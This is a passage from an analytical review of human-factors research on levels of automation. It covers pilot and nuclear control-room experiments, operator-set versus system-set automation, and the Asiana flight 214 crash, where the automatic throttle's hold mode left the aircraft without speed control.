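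The pilots responded more slowly when the computer did more, which Hancock attributes to their checking on the weapons. Under partial automation (level 5 on the ten-level scale), the computer did nothing without the pilot's consent, so a pilot could safely look away from the targets to the gauges. Under full automation (level 7), the computer could fire at any moment, and the pilots, who knew they would have to report how many targets it had destroyed correctly, kept watching the area where the targets appeared.

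Targeting was a well-separated module in the sense that automating it did not change who steered or who watched the gauges. But changing a single action within it still affected how well the pilots did both jobs. A designer who tested only the targeting module would have missed this effect.

Hancock's performance results give only limited support to his conclusion that pilots should keep control of weapon release, although he says they support it directly. Full automation was better for steering and partial automation was better for the gauges by about half a second, and Hancock acknowledges that it is hard to weigh one against the other. He could not compare pilots' targeting performance across all the conditions, because with full automation the computer did the targeting. The stronger reason for leaving the release to a pilot is that somebody has to answer for the decision to fire.

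The experiment also provides little evidence about how well the pilots took over after a mistake, because the computer made its only mistake in each automated trial on the last target. The pilots did notice almost every mistake. Hancock found fewer changes in performance among these practised professionals than earlier studies had found among undergraduates, and he warned that some of what researchers believe about automation may apply only to people who are new to the work.

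### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology had much stronger doubts. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four experiments in simulated nuclear control rooms and found little sign of the expected trade-off.

In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant, so they seemed likely to lose track of it. The researchers looked for signs of this in performance scores, awareness measures, video, interviews and the judgment of an expert who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that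 the expected loss of performance was absent.

A 1998 experiment raised doubts about whether the degree of automation in a real plant can be measured. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce their classification from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. They counted automatic actions and subtracted manual ones, compared how long each lasted, and tried separate counts for different kinds of device. These formulas gave conflicting results, and almost any classification of a scenario was possible. The order of automation levels is obvious in a laboratory task with one automated function, but two reasonable people can rank the same situation differently in a plant with many interlocks, controllers and automatic programs.

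The other two experiments, both from 2002, varied the automation of procedures, the written steps that operators follow during tests and emergencies. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, but the degree of automation had no effect on how well participants handled failures, or on their awareness or workload. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the automated system, and most of them may have been engineers rather than licensed operators, so the lack of effect could have several causes.

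The dispute came to centre on the second procedure experiment, reported in Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which replicates the whole control room, tested the plant's pressure relief system either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close. The researchers measured how the crews handled the failure, their workload and how well they understood the situation.

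Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack prediction was that it would fall. The degree of automation showed no effect on workload or performance in the failure scenario. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, together with Angelina Sebok, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). Their most important objection is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect predicts trouble when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. In the nuclear experiment, the valve failed while the procedure system meant to help the crew kept working. A better aid would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve.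 To test the prediction, the experimenters would have had to switch off the procedure system or make it suggest a wrong step.

Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness, which tested how well operators knew the importance of various plant readings in a given situation. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Someone with good general knowledge of the plant could therefore score well on this measure with little idea of what was happening at that moment.

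In their own ratings, however, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as the degree of automation rose, and this trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave it little weight because performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues thought it deserved more, since the rating questions came closest to the subject of the dispute. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. They added that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference.

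The objection about the valve is decisive for the result on failure performance, because the experiment did not test what happens when the automated procedures themselves fail. It shows only that making the procedures more automated did not noticeably harm the handling of a plant fault. The result on awareness is harder to dismiss, because a small number of crews can explain a missing effect but not an effect in the opposite direction. However, that effect was right at the threshold of significance and depends on the disputed measure.

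Jamieson and Skraaning make the stronger argument about the earlier evidence. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis had participants other than students, and that some of these participants were military personnel working outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect on that or any other measure. The meta-analysis therefore contains no evidence that professionals recover worse from a complete breakdown when the degree of automation is higher.

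There is at least one contrary result for automation that gives wrong advice rather than breaking down completely. Onnasch and colleagues cite a 2001 study of airline pilots by Sarter and Schroeder as an example of the full trade-off, in which automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues included only the routine benefit in their calculations, perhaps because their failure measure covered only complete breakdowns. The result matters for the argument about professionals because the pilots flew complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator.

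In the reply, Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of realistic studies was a drawback of their meta-analysis, and leave open whether the effect applies to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels can support useful predictions about simple work. Neither side's data can establish how well a professional crew copes when an aid it has come to rely on fails.

Other studies of procedures in nuclear plants have produced mixed results. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures gave good performance and a lower workload but reduced situation awareness. This agrees with the meta-analysis and contradicts the awareness result in the experiment with licensed crews. Hall et al. (2023) found some benefits from computerised procedures that displayed plant readings but had no built-in controls, although the results only partly supported the experiment's predictions.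 This design is roughly where Onnasch and colleagues would place the boundary, since the machine supplies information and the operator still acts.

Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared workload at two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency, with the same participants working at both. Workload matters to the crew, but a difference in workload would not show whether they could carry on if the automated procedure stopped.

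Outside nuclear power, Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload in a complex control environment fell as the level of automation rose, during both normal and disrupted work. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level. Balfe et al. took this as a strong case for automation, but noted that a middle level could provide much of the benefit at less cost. A disruption in the work is not necessarily a failure of the automation, so this result has the same limitation as the one involving the broken valve.

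The gap in the evidence affects safety guidance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) acknowledges that it bases much of its human factors guidance on operating experience and on research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount on experiments in a nuclear setting.

### Levels as a design tool

The nuclear dispute is part of a wider argument about whether levels of automation help people design systems. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy as a framework, because the levels focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with people. A year later Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues listed the idea that levels are scientifically useful among the "deadly myths" of autonomous systems.

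Several airlines initially defined levels of automation as a simple ladder in their policies, but experience led them to conclude that no such ladder existed, according to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. A pilot can select the autopilot, automatic throttle, flight management system and flight director (which displays steering guidance) independently. One pilot may use the autopilot while controlling the throttle manually, and another may do the reverse, but neither combination is a higher level of automation. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

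Engineers who automate oil drilling reached a similar view. At a 2014 workshop, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, described two of the best-known scales and asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody did. Jamieson, who was in the audience, asked whether he had understood correctly, and Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction unfit for designing drilling automation.

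The airlines' experience counts against giving a whole cockpit one level of automation, but much less against giving each task its own level, which is how the scale works when a system consists of task modules. A designer can still specify that the machine may hold the aircraft's speed without approval but needs approval to change its route. Jamieson and Skraaning object that if every task has its own level, and the levels may also change with the situation, the theory describes individual arrangements and no longer offers general predictions.

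David Kaber, Endsley's co-author, defended levels of automation in a 2018 paper. According to a reply by Jamieson and Skraaning, he acknowledged that experiments had produced inconsistent results and that existing models might not describe how operators behave in complex systems. But he considered levels handy and the best that human factors researchers had to offer designers, so he saw no reason to discard them before a replacement was available. He wanted more detailed models, tied more closely to actual performance, and cited the car industry's adoption of a scale as evidence that levels are useful.

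His critics doubt that more detail would help. A more detailed model needs more data on how people perform each task under each arrangement, and they cite a warning from 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would. They also argue that a model with poor predictions may mislead the designer of a safety-critical system, who would be better off knowing that no reliable prediction exists. They note that the car industry's scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect how the car moves.

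Kaber's defence of levels is more convincing when they are used for describing automation than for making predictions. An operator who knows the level knows what will happen if they do nothing, whether or not the lumberjack effect is real. *Designing by Degree* uses levels descriptively, as a shared language for designers, and combines them with patterns for organising teams of people and machines.

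A shared language does not help with some design decisions. While planning for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and his colleagues had to decide whether operators should deal with many automatic agents or with one that coordinated the rest. They also had to decide whether one crew member should communicate with the automation or everyone should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation.

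## Who should change the automation, the operator or the system

The right amount of automation can change during a shift, so a level that designers fix in advance will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. Either the operator can adjust the level, which is called adaptable automation, or the system can, which is called adaptive automation.

Operators who change a setting themselves know that it has changed, and usually know why. But managing the settings takes time and attention, which operators have least of when they most need help. An adaptive system saves them this work, but it may change what the machine does without their noticing, as happened on the Royal Majesty when the satellite signal was lost. Researchers have tested both arguments but have rarely compared them directly.

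### Four ways to run a chemical plant

In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) asked whether operators who choose their own settings can get the benefits of automation without the poorer recovery from failures. Their simulated plant at Idaho National Laboratory mixed hot water with an invented chemical for two customers. The operator had to keep seven quantities within limits: the level and temperature of a heater tank, the level of a storage tank, and the level and concentration of each of two mixing tanks.

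Sixteen employees of the laboratory took part, four of whom had experience as process operators. Each spent about ten hours on the experiment over five sessions. The first was for training, and participants had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before they could continue. In each of the other sessions, they worked for 20 minutes under each of four arrangements:

- Manual: the participant set every pump, valve and heater.
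- Intermediate: when a quantity was about to leave its limits, the computer proposed a correction and carried it out if the participant confirmed it. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale.
- Adaptable: the participant could give the computer any of four sections of the plant, or take them back. The sections were the heater tank, the storage tank and the two mixing tanks.
- Automatic: the computer ran everything, though the participant could take back any single pump or valve.

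The adaptable arrangement had four on/off switches but allowed only six of the 16 possible configurations, because the computer could run a section only if it also ran the one before it. Participants could automate the heater and mix by hand, but not the reverse.

In each 20-minute trial, a customer's order changed twice, and each time the participant had a minute to adjust a mixing tank. A pump feeding one of the mixing tanks also developed a fault twice: either its automatic control failed, or it began to lose flow without any direct warning. The computer could not correct these faults, so the participant had to set the pump by hand, first taking back control if the computer was running it. The table gives the average number of seconds in each one-minute period that the plant was outside its limits.

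| Arrangement | Before a change in the order | During the change | After the change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Le Blanc and colleagues concluded that adaptable automation had only partly delivered the expected benefits. It performed nearly as well as full automation during normal operation, but participants handled faults worse than they did with the intermediate arrangement.

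Compared with manual control, full automation saved 7.0 seconds in the minute after a change and added 10.9 seconds after a fault. Adaptable automation gave 83% of that benefit with 56% of the harm, and the intermediate arrangement gave 19% and 11%. The better choice depends on how often faults occur. If every second counts equally, the three minutes around one change and the minute after one fault add up to 21.3 seconds with adaptable automation, the lowest total of the four. With two changes for every fault, full automation would have the lowest total, at 27.7 seconds compared with 30.7 for adaptable automation. In a real plant, faults would be much rarer than one every ten minutes. That favours full automation in this calculation, but operators who rarely see a fault would probably be slower to catch one.

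Choosing the settings did not help with faults, probably because recovery depends on who was running the pump when it failed, not on who chose that setting. A participant who had given a mixing tank to the computer had to notice the fault, take the pump back and find the right flow, just like a participant in the automatic arrangement. In the intermediate arrangement, participants had made or approved the latest corrections, so they had a recent idea of what the pump should be doing.

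The faults affected only pumps at the mixing tanks, so participants with adaptable automation who automated the heater and storage tanks and did the mixing by hand should have coped about as well as in manual control. Le Blanc and colleagues do not say how participants set the switches, so it is unclear whether few of them tried this or whether it failed to help.

The averages are also uncertain. Le Blanc and colleagues give no significance tests, and one participant had 23 safety shutdowns after 29 faults, nearly half of the shutdowns among all 16 participants. Participants were still improving when the experiment ended. Their time outside limits after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first experimental day to 8.1 seconds on the fourth. In an earlier version of the experiment, 101 psychology students with much less training did no better with adaptable automation than with the intermediate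 arrangement.

The results also do not show that poorer awareness caused the slower recovery. The simulation froze three times in each trial so that participants could answer questions about the plant. On recent events, they scored 5.81 out of 6 in manual control, 5.74 in the two middle arrangements and 5.73 in automatic control. A difference of less than a tenth of a point seems too small to explain why the plant was outside its limits almost three times as long.

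This experiment gives little support to the worry about extra work. Participants rated their workload highest under manual control, followed by the intermediate, adaptable and automatic arrangements. They apparently found it easier to set a few switches than to approve corrections one at a time. But this was a mild test, because participants could set four switches at the start of a trial and leave them alone.

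### Calling a plan by name

Le Blanc and colleagues modelled their switches on a more ambitious design for supervising uncrewed aircraft. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Miller and Parasuraman proposed that operators delegate to machines much as a manager delegates to a capable subordinate. The manager can specify only the result, or also some of the steps. Either way, both need the same understanding of what the job consists of, from the whole mission down to single actions. Miller and Parasuraman based their design on a sports team's playbook, which lets the coach call a play by name because the players already know the moves.

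Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes an early "Playbook" for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator first chooses one of three named plans, such as Airfield Denial, an attack meant to stop an enemy from using an airfield. In the software's template for this plan, the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may also suppress air defences before or during the attack. After marking the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map, the operator can press "Finish Plan", and the software chooses the aircraft and works out the rest of the plan. A usable plan for several aircraft takes as few as five selections.

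An operator who cares how the aircraft arrive can open the fly-in step and choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed. The next layer down contains the separate legs of the route and the take-off, where the operator can restrict the altitude. The operator can stop at any layer. The software must keep to whatever the operator has specified, and either fills in the rest or reports that it cannot, for example because the targets are too far away for the fuel on board.

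This lets the operator set many switches at once by choosing one name, so only departures from the template need attention. But the name has to mean the same thing to the operator as it does in the software. An operator who assumes that Airfield Denial always includes suppressing air defences, when the template treats this as optional, could send aircraft into defended airspace. A template can also go out of date during a mission. For example, if an aircraft is already flying, the plan no longer needs a take-off. Miller lists this kind of adjustment among the challenges of using a playbook in real time.

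Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants led up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both. In the first experiment, the playbook helped participants win more often and faster when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, they performed best when they could combine plays with waypoints, although they rated the workload slightly higher.

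The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how general a command could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or several. Participants did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

The extra-work argument predicts this pattern. Each additional robot gives the operator another choice to make, and choosing may eventually take as much time as a better choice saves. But the experiment did not isolate that cause, and eight robots may have been too many to follow with any interface.

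### Different levels for different tasks

In the playbooks that Miller had helped build by 2005, the software generally drew up a plan and submitted it for approval. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, proposed that operators also decide how much authority the software has over each part of a plan. His example has four steps: taking off, flying to a target, photographing the target, and a closing step. The operator might insist on approving the first step, leave the flight entirely to the software, accept only recommendations about the photographs, and ask to be notified about the last step. Miller lists six levels of authority, not counting none at all, so the four steps allow 1,296 combinations, compared with six if every step has the same level.

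Experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory suggest that mixing levels of automation across tasks can cause trouble. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of them in which one person supervised several simulated aircraft. When new imaging tasks arrived, participants assigned them to aircraft and then changed the aircraft's routes. They completed both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Similar levels also worked better in a follow-up with a heavier workload. Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as evidence of mode errors, in which participants acted on a mistaken belief about how the automation was set.

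The automation level of one job affected performance on the other, even though the two jobs, assigning tasks and changing routes, look like separate modules. Ruff and Calhoun warn that finely adjusting the level from task to task could cancel out the benefit of automating. But the researchers chose the levels in these experiments. Operators who chose the mixture themselves might have remembered it better, as the argument for adaptable automation predicts.

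### When the system makes the change

In later experiments with the same simulation, the software, rather than the operator, changed the level of automation. It tracked participants' performance on five types of task and gave them more help with one, analysing images, when performance fell. Participants did better at image analysis and at other tasks than with a fixed level. They also preferred this approach and felt it reduced their workload.

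However, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun suspected that the automation itself improved performance at high levels, making it harder for participants to meet the criteria for going back down. The rule therefore tended to keep people at levels where they were more likely to become complacent. When the researchers made it easier to go down than up, the software kept participants at lower levels, and they still analyzed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

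The timing of the changes may have had little to do with these gains. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared a group whose level of automation changed in response to performance with a group whose level changed after set amounts of time. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance. A change of level may therefore help by renewing people's attention, whatever triggers it. But the experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a real difference, and the level changed more often in the performance group. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with matched pairs, in which one person's performance would trigger the changes and their partner would get the same changes at the same times.

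Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared operator-set and system-set automation in 2012. In some trials, a performance trigger changed the automation level of the image task, and in others, participants could change it whenever they liked. According to Ruff and Calhoun, participants did slightly better on a separate change-detection task when they controlled the level themselves, but took slightly longer to analyse the images.

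These results give some support to both arguments. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating may help keep operators alert to the unexpected, and they attribute the slower image analysis to the work of managing the level. However, the effects were small, and participants had only one level to manage. Participants may also have chosen different levels from those the software would have set, so part of either effect could come from the level rather than from who controlled it. Calhoun argued for operator-set automation in a review ten years later. The 2012 results are consistent with that preference but too weak to establish it.

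Participants' choices also varied with personality. Highly extraverted people chose the highest level, at which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose a level that required their consent. Two operators doing the same work could therefore leave the same machine at different levels, and a colleague taking over at the end of a shift might not know which one was set. This problem remains when the system sets the level, because the number and timing of the changes also varied considerably from person to person.

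### Making it easier to switch

Later research gives more support to letting the system change the automation, under some conditions. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when the system responded to events or to the operator's state, made its changes visible and let the operator override them quickly. Changes triggered by performance caused problems when they were opaque or badly timed, and they could narrow operators' attention or weaken their skills. A system that operators can override at once is partly adaptable, so its success only partly supports leaving changes to the system.

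Operators can also predict some triggers better than others. Chu and Rouse's early rule changed the automation based on the number of waiting items, which an operator can count, but a score that combines performance on five tasks is much harder to track.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) presents 14 design rules drawn from a review of 120 articles and revised after practitioners had tried them. One rule is to show the machine's current mode, what it does in that mode and what will make it change to another. This matters most when the system makes the changes. Another rule is to let operators increase or reduce their involvement as fast as the work requires. A switch alone does not satisfy this rule, because operators whose other duties leave them no time to use it are responsible for actions they cannot control.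 By this standard, a playbook that suits a person with four robots might not suit a person with eight. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical testing.

Some settings may not be worth offering to operators. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied how much information an automated aid should give about itself. Greater transparency helped people use the aid more accurately, but letting them choose the level of transparency did not improve accuracy over a fixed setting. When operators do no better by choosing, a designer can pick a good setting for them.

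When operators do need to choose how much to automate, designers can make switching quicker. Ruff and Calhoun describe FLEX-IT, an Air Force prototype that let a pilot switch between flying an uncrewed aircraft by hand and starting a series of automated tasks with a spoken command. Nineteen operators of uncrewed aircraft found it promising, but they had seen only storyboards and a demonstration. A small experiment then tested an intermediate mode, in which people used the stick and throttle to draw the path an aircraft would fly next. Drawing the path usually took less than a minute, and the researchers estimated that it saved 90% of the time a pilot would spend flying the same path by hand. That figure compares only drawing time with flying time, so it leaves out the attention the pilot would still need to give the aircraft as it followed the path.

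## Asiana flight 214: an automatic throttle that depended on another mode

In the Air Force experiments, people worked more slowly when two related jobs had different levels of automation, possibly because they lost track of the settings. Airline crews manage a mixture of settings on every flight. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco after its speed had fallen 34 knots below the target. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot believed the automatic throttle was controlling the speed. It was on and had no fault, but he had unknowingly put it into a mode in which it did not adjust the engines.

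### Two ways to control speed

A 777's automatic flight controls include three modules that the crew can switch on and off separately. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, including the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose. The flight directors, one for each pilot, display bars that a pilot can follow when flying by hand. The automatic throttle moves the thrust levers, which set the engine power. The autopilot and flight directors share one set of modes, and the throttle has its own.

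The modules depend on each other because an aircraft slows down if its nose rises or its power drops, so the automation can hold a target speed by adjusting either. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot uses the nose to keep a chosen rate of descent, and the throttle adjusts the power to hold the speed. In flight level change mode, which takes the aircraft to a selected altitude, the throttle sets the power for a climb or descent, and the autopilot uses the nose to hold the speed.

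The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and a case study by the pilot James Albright reproduces much of the board's report, including a list of the automatic throttle's five modes. The throttle controls speed only in speed mode. In hold mode, the motors that move the levers have no power, so the levers stay where they are until a pilot moves them. During a flight level change, the throttle goes into hold mode when the levers reach idle in a descent, or when a pilot overrides them by hand.

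Hold mode is harmless while the autopilot controls the plane's speed by raising or lowering the nose. The crew of flight 214 were flying this way six minutes before the crash, descending through 6,300 feet at 211 knots.

### The approach to San Francisco

The pilot flying was a trainee captain with 9,684 flight hours but only 33.5 in the 777, according to Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*. The captain in the other seat was on his first flight as an instructor, and a first officer sat behind them as an observer. The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. The trainee had never landed a 777 without it outside a simulator, and told investigators he felt stressed about doing so.

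About 14 nautical miles from the runway, an air traffic controller told the crew to slow to 180 knots and keep that speed until 5 miles out. The aircraft was in flight level change mode, so the autopilot slowed it by raising the nose, and the descent rate fell to about 300 feet per minute. The trainee then selected vertical speed mode on the autopilot. This also switched the automatic throttle from hold to speed mode, so it controlled speed again even though he had not touched the throttle.

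The pilot set a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, which was too slow, and 5 miles from the runway the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. When test pilots from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to land from that position in a simulator, they could not steady the approach by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate.

Meanwhile, as a normal preparation for landing, the trainee had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, the height the aircraft would climb to if he abandoned the landing. He then selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster. Because 3,000 feet was above the aircraft, the levers moved forward and the nose rose to begin a climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Overriding the levers put the throttle into hold, about seven seconds after he had selected flight level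 change.

| Time | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Throttle mode | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:25:55 | 2,085 | 174 | Speed | The aircraft is 5 miles out and too high |
| 11:26:26 | 1,550 | 172 | Thrust | The trainee selects flight level change |
| 11:26:29 | 1,500 | 169 | Thrust | He disconnects the autopilot |
| 11:26:33 | About 1,400 | 165–169 | Hold | The levers reach idle |
| 11:27:15 | 500 | 137 | Hold | The speed passes through its target |
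| 11:27:31 | 219 | 122 | Hold | The runway lights show the aircraft well below its path |
| 11:27:39 | 124 | 114 | Hold | A caution alert sounds |
| 11:27:47 | 39 | 103 | Thrust | The speed reaches its lowest point, after the instructor has pushed the levers forward |
| 11:27:50 | – | 106 | Thrust | The aircraft hits the seawall |

The crew came close to restoring speed control by accident. About 15 seconds before the aircraft passed 1,000 feet, the trainee called for "flight director off". Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning off both flight directors on a visual approach, then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on. If the autopilot is already disconnected, having both off at once resets the throttle to speed mode. According to the NTSB investigators' slides, *Operational Factors*, the two flight directors on flight 214 were never off at the same time. The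 instructor had turned off the trainee's and left his own on.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) concluded that the throttle would have maintained 137 knots if both switches had been off at the same time. Pilots use these switches to remove guidance bars from their displays, so they would have little reason to connect the switches with engine power. The bars that showed how to hold the speed by raising or lowering the nose were now only on the instructor's display.

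### What the pilots believed

The trainee told investigators he believed that the automatic throttle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on. He thought it would resume control when he let go of the levers and add full power if the aircraft became too slow. He had followed Asiana's training programme, but he was not confident that he understood the system.

His last belief was partly true. The throttle has a "wake-up" feature that can switch it on and add power at low speed. According to Informa Markets, an instructor had demonstrated this to the captain in a simulator, and he was "astonished". But the feature works when the throttle is disconnected, not when it is connected and in hold mode, so the throttle could have provided more protection if it had been off.

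Both main flight displays showed the change as the word "HOLD" at the top, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it. In AeroSafety World, the NTSB investigator William Bramble gave several reasons: the trainee had not announced that he was selecting flight level change, the instructor was busy with the flaps, and the lesson had blurred the division of work between them.

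The pilots also took a long time to notice the falling speed, about 17 seconds for the instructor and at least 24 for the trainee. Bramble explained that people look where they expect to find something that needs attention. A pilot who believes the automatic throttle is controlling the speed has less reason to check the speed himself, especially when he is also trying to correct the height. Albright points out that the trainee would have felt that the levers were at idle if he had kept a hand on them, since in a Boeing they move even when the automation is controlling them.

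Reading "HOLD" would have helped only a pilot who knew what it implied. Investigators asked four Asiana instructor captains to predict what the throttle would do after a similar sequence of actions. Two correctly said it would go into hold, one didn't know, and one thought it would stay in speed mode. A simulator instructor had trained Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 but learned only in 2012 that hold mode gave no protection against low speed.

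Board member Robert Sumwalt argued in a statement that such misunderstandings were common. A ground instructor at Asiana had three times seen the throttle fail to maintain speed and had told students this was an "anomaly", although the system was designed to work that way. In 2010, the same behaviour alarmed an FAA test pilot flying a Boeing 787, which has essentially the same throttle logic as the 777, even though he had 500 hours in the 777. FlightGlobal reported that the head of training at a large airline told the NTSB he didn't think the behaviour was widely known.

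These few cases cannot show what share of 777 pilots misunderstood the throttle, but they make it hard to blame the error on one poorly prepared trainee. Sumwalt also said that Boeing clarified the 787's manuals after the test pilot complained but did nothing for the 777. The claim about the 777 may be too strong, because the simulator instructor said he had learned about hold mode from an update to that plane's manual.

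Nadine Sarter and David Woods had described this kind of problem in the early 1990s. They had airline pilots fly a simulated trip with events chosen to test whether the pilots understood the flight management system and knew which mode it was in. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but gaps in their knowledge appeared in unusual ones, particularly when time was short. Both conditions were present on Flight 214. Flight level change usually produces a descent when a pilot selects it on the way to land, but this time it began a climb, and the trainee had seconds to react.

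Pilots learn much of how the automatic flight system works on the job. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the system until they had flown the aircraft on airline routes for about three months. They estimated that 42% of what they knew about it came from that experience rather than from the classroom. The study did not test whether their understanding was correct. Routine flying also teaches little about a combination of modes that rarely occurs. The instructor on flight 214 had 3,208 hours in the 777, but when he saw the speed at 120 knots, he thought the automatic throttle might not be working.

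### How far the design was to blame

The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists four probable causes, all errors by the crew: they mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, they did not monitor the speed adequately, and they were late to abandon the landing. The first of five contributing factors was the complexity of the throttle, autopilot and flight directors, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were non-standard communication between the pilots, the trainee's lack of training in visual approaches, the instructor's poor supervision, and fatigue.

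Boeing told the NTSB that all the aircraft's systems had functioned as expected and "did not contribute to the accident", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing’s Automation Eyed in Asiana Crash Investigation* (2014). A spokesman added that the pilots would have avoided the crash if they had abandoned the landing, as the airline's procedures required. Asiana accepted that its pilots were at fault but also blamed the throttle's logic and called the low-speed warning "inadequate", AIN (2014) reported.

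Boeing is right that the throttle did what its engineers intended, but pilots can still make a fatal error with such a machine, so the design could still have contributed to the crash. If instructors and a test pilot also mispredict the machine's behaviour, the design is at least part of the explanation.

Boeing's point about abandoning the landing is stronger. The speed fell below 132 knots, the reference speed for landing, 27 seconds before impact. Tests showed that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground if the crew had started to climb away 11 seconds before impact. So for about 16 seconds, the crew could probably have saved the aircraft by checking the airspeed and climbing away, whatever they believed about the throttle. They also had reason to abandon the landing earlier. At 500 feet, the speed was correct, but the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead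 of about 700, and the engines were at 24% instead of about 56%.

But a designer cannot rely on crews to abandon such landings. The NTSB cites industry statistics that pilots continue about 97% of unstable approaches to landing. The caution alert offered little extra protection, because engineers had designed it for low speed at cruising altitude. It sounded 11 seconds before impact, and the instructor pushed the levers forward with six to seven seconds left. The engines were at about 92% and still accelerating when the aircraft hit the seawall.

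The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, including 15 to the FAA and two to Boeing. It called for better training and a simpler design, and also for more practice in flying by hand, because Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible. More practice might have helped the trainee notice the falling speed sooner, but it would not have taught him what hold mode did.

In an emergency, a pilot needs to predict what each module will do next. On flight 214, what the modules would do depended on the throttle's mode, the autopilot's mode, whether the autopilot was connected and the positions of two flight director switches. The trainee's rule was that the throttle controls the speed whenever it is on, which ignored all of these conditions. The rule appears to work through most of an ordinary flight because either the throttle or the autopilot is holding the speed, and the pilot sees the same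 result either way. Experience could therefore have strengthened the trainee's belief in the rule without testing it.

### Searching for the trap in advance

Designers can look for such traps before anyone flies the aircraft. They write down the machine's states and the actions that move it from one to another, then do the same for the operator's simpler picture of the machine. A computer runs the two side by side, trying every sequence of actions until it finds a point where the machine would do something the operator doesn't expect. The computer scientist John Rushby, and separately Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, developed versions of this method around 2000.

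A simplified throttle and autopilot have four states:

| State | Autopilot | Throttle | What holds the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | Speed mode | The throttle |
| B | On | Hold | The autopilot, using the nose |
| C | Off | Speed mode | The throttle |
| D | Off | Hold | Nothing except the pilot |

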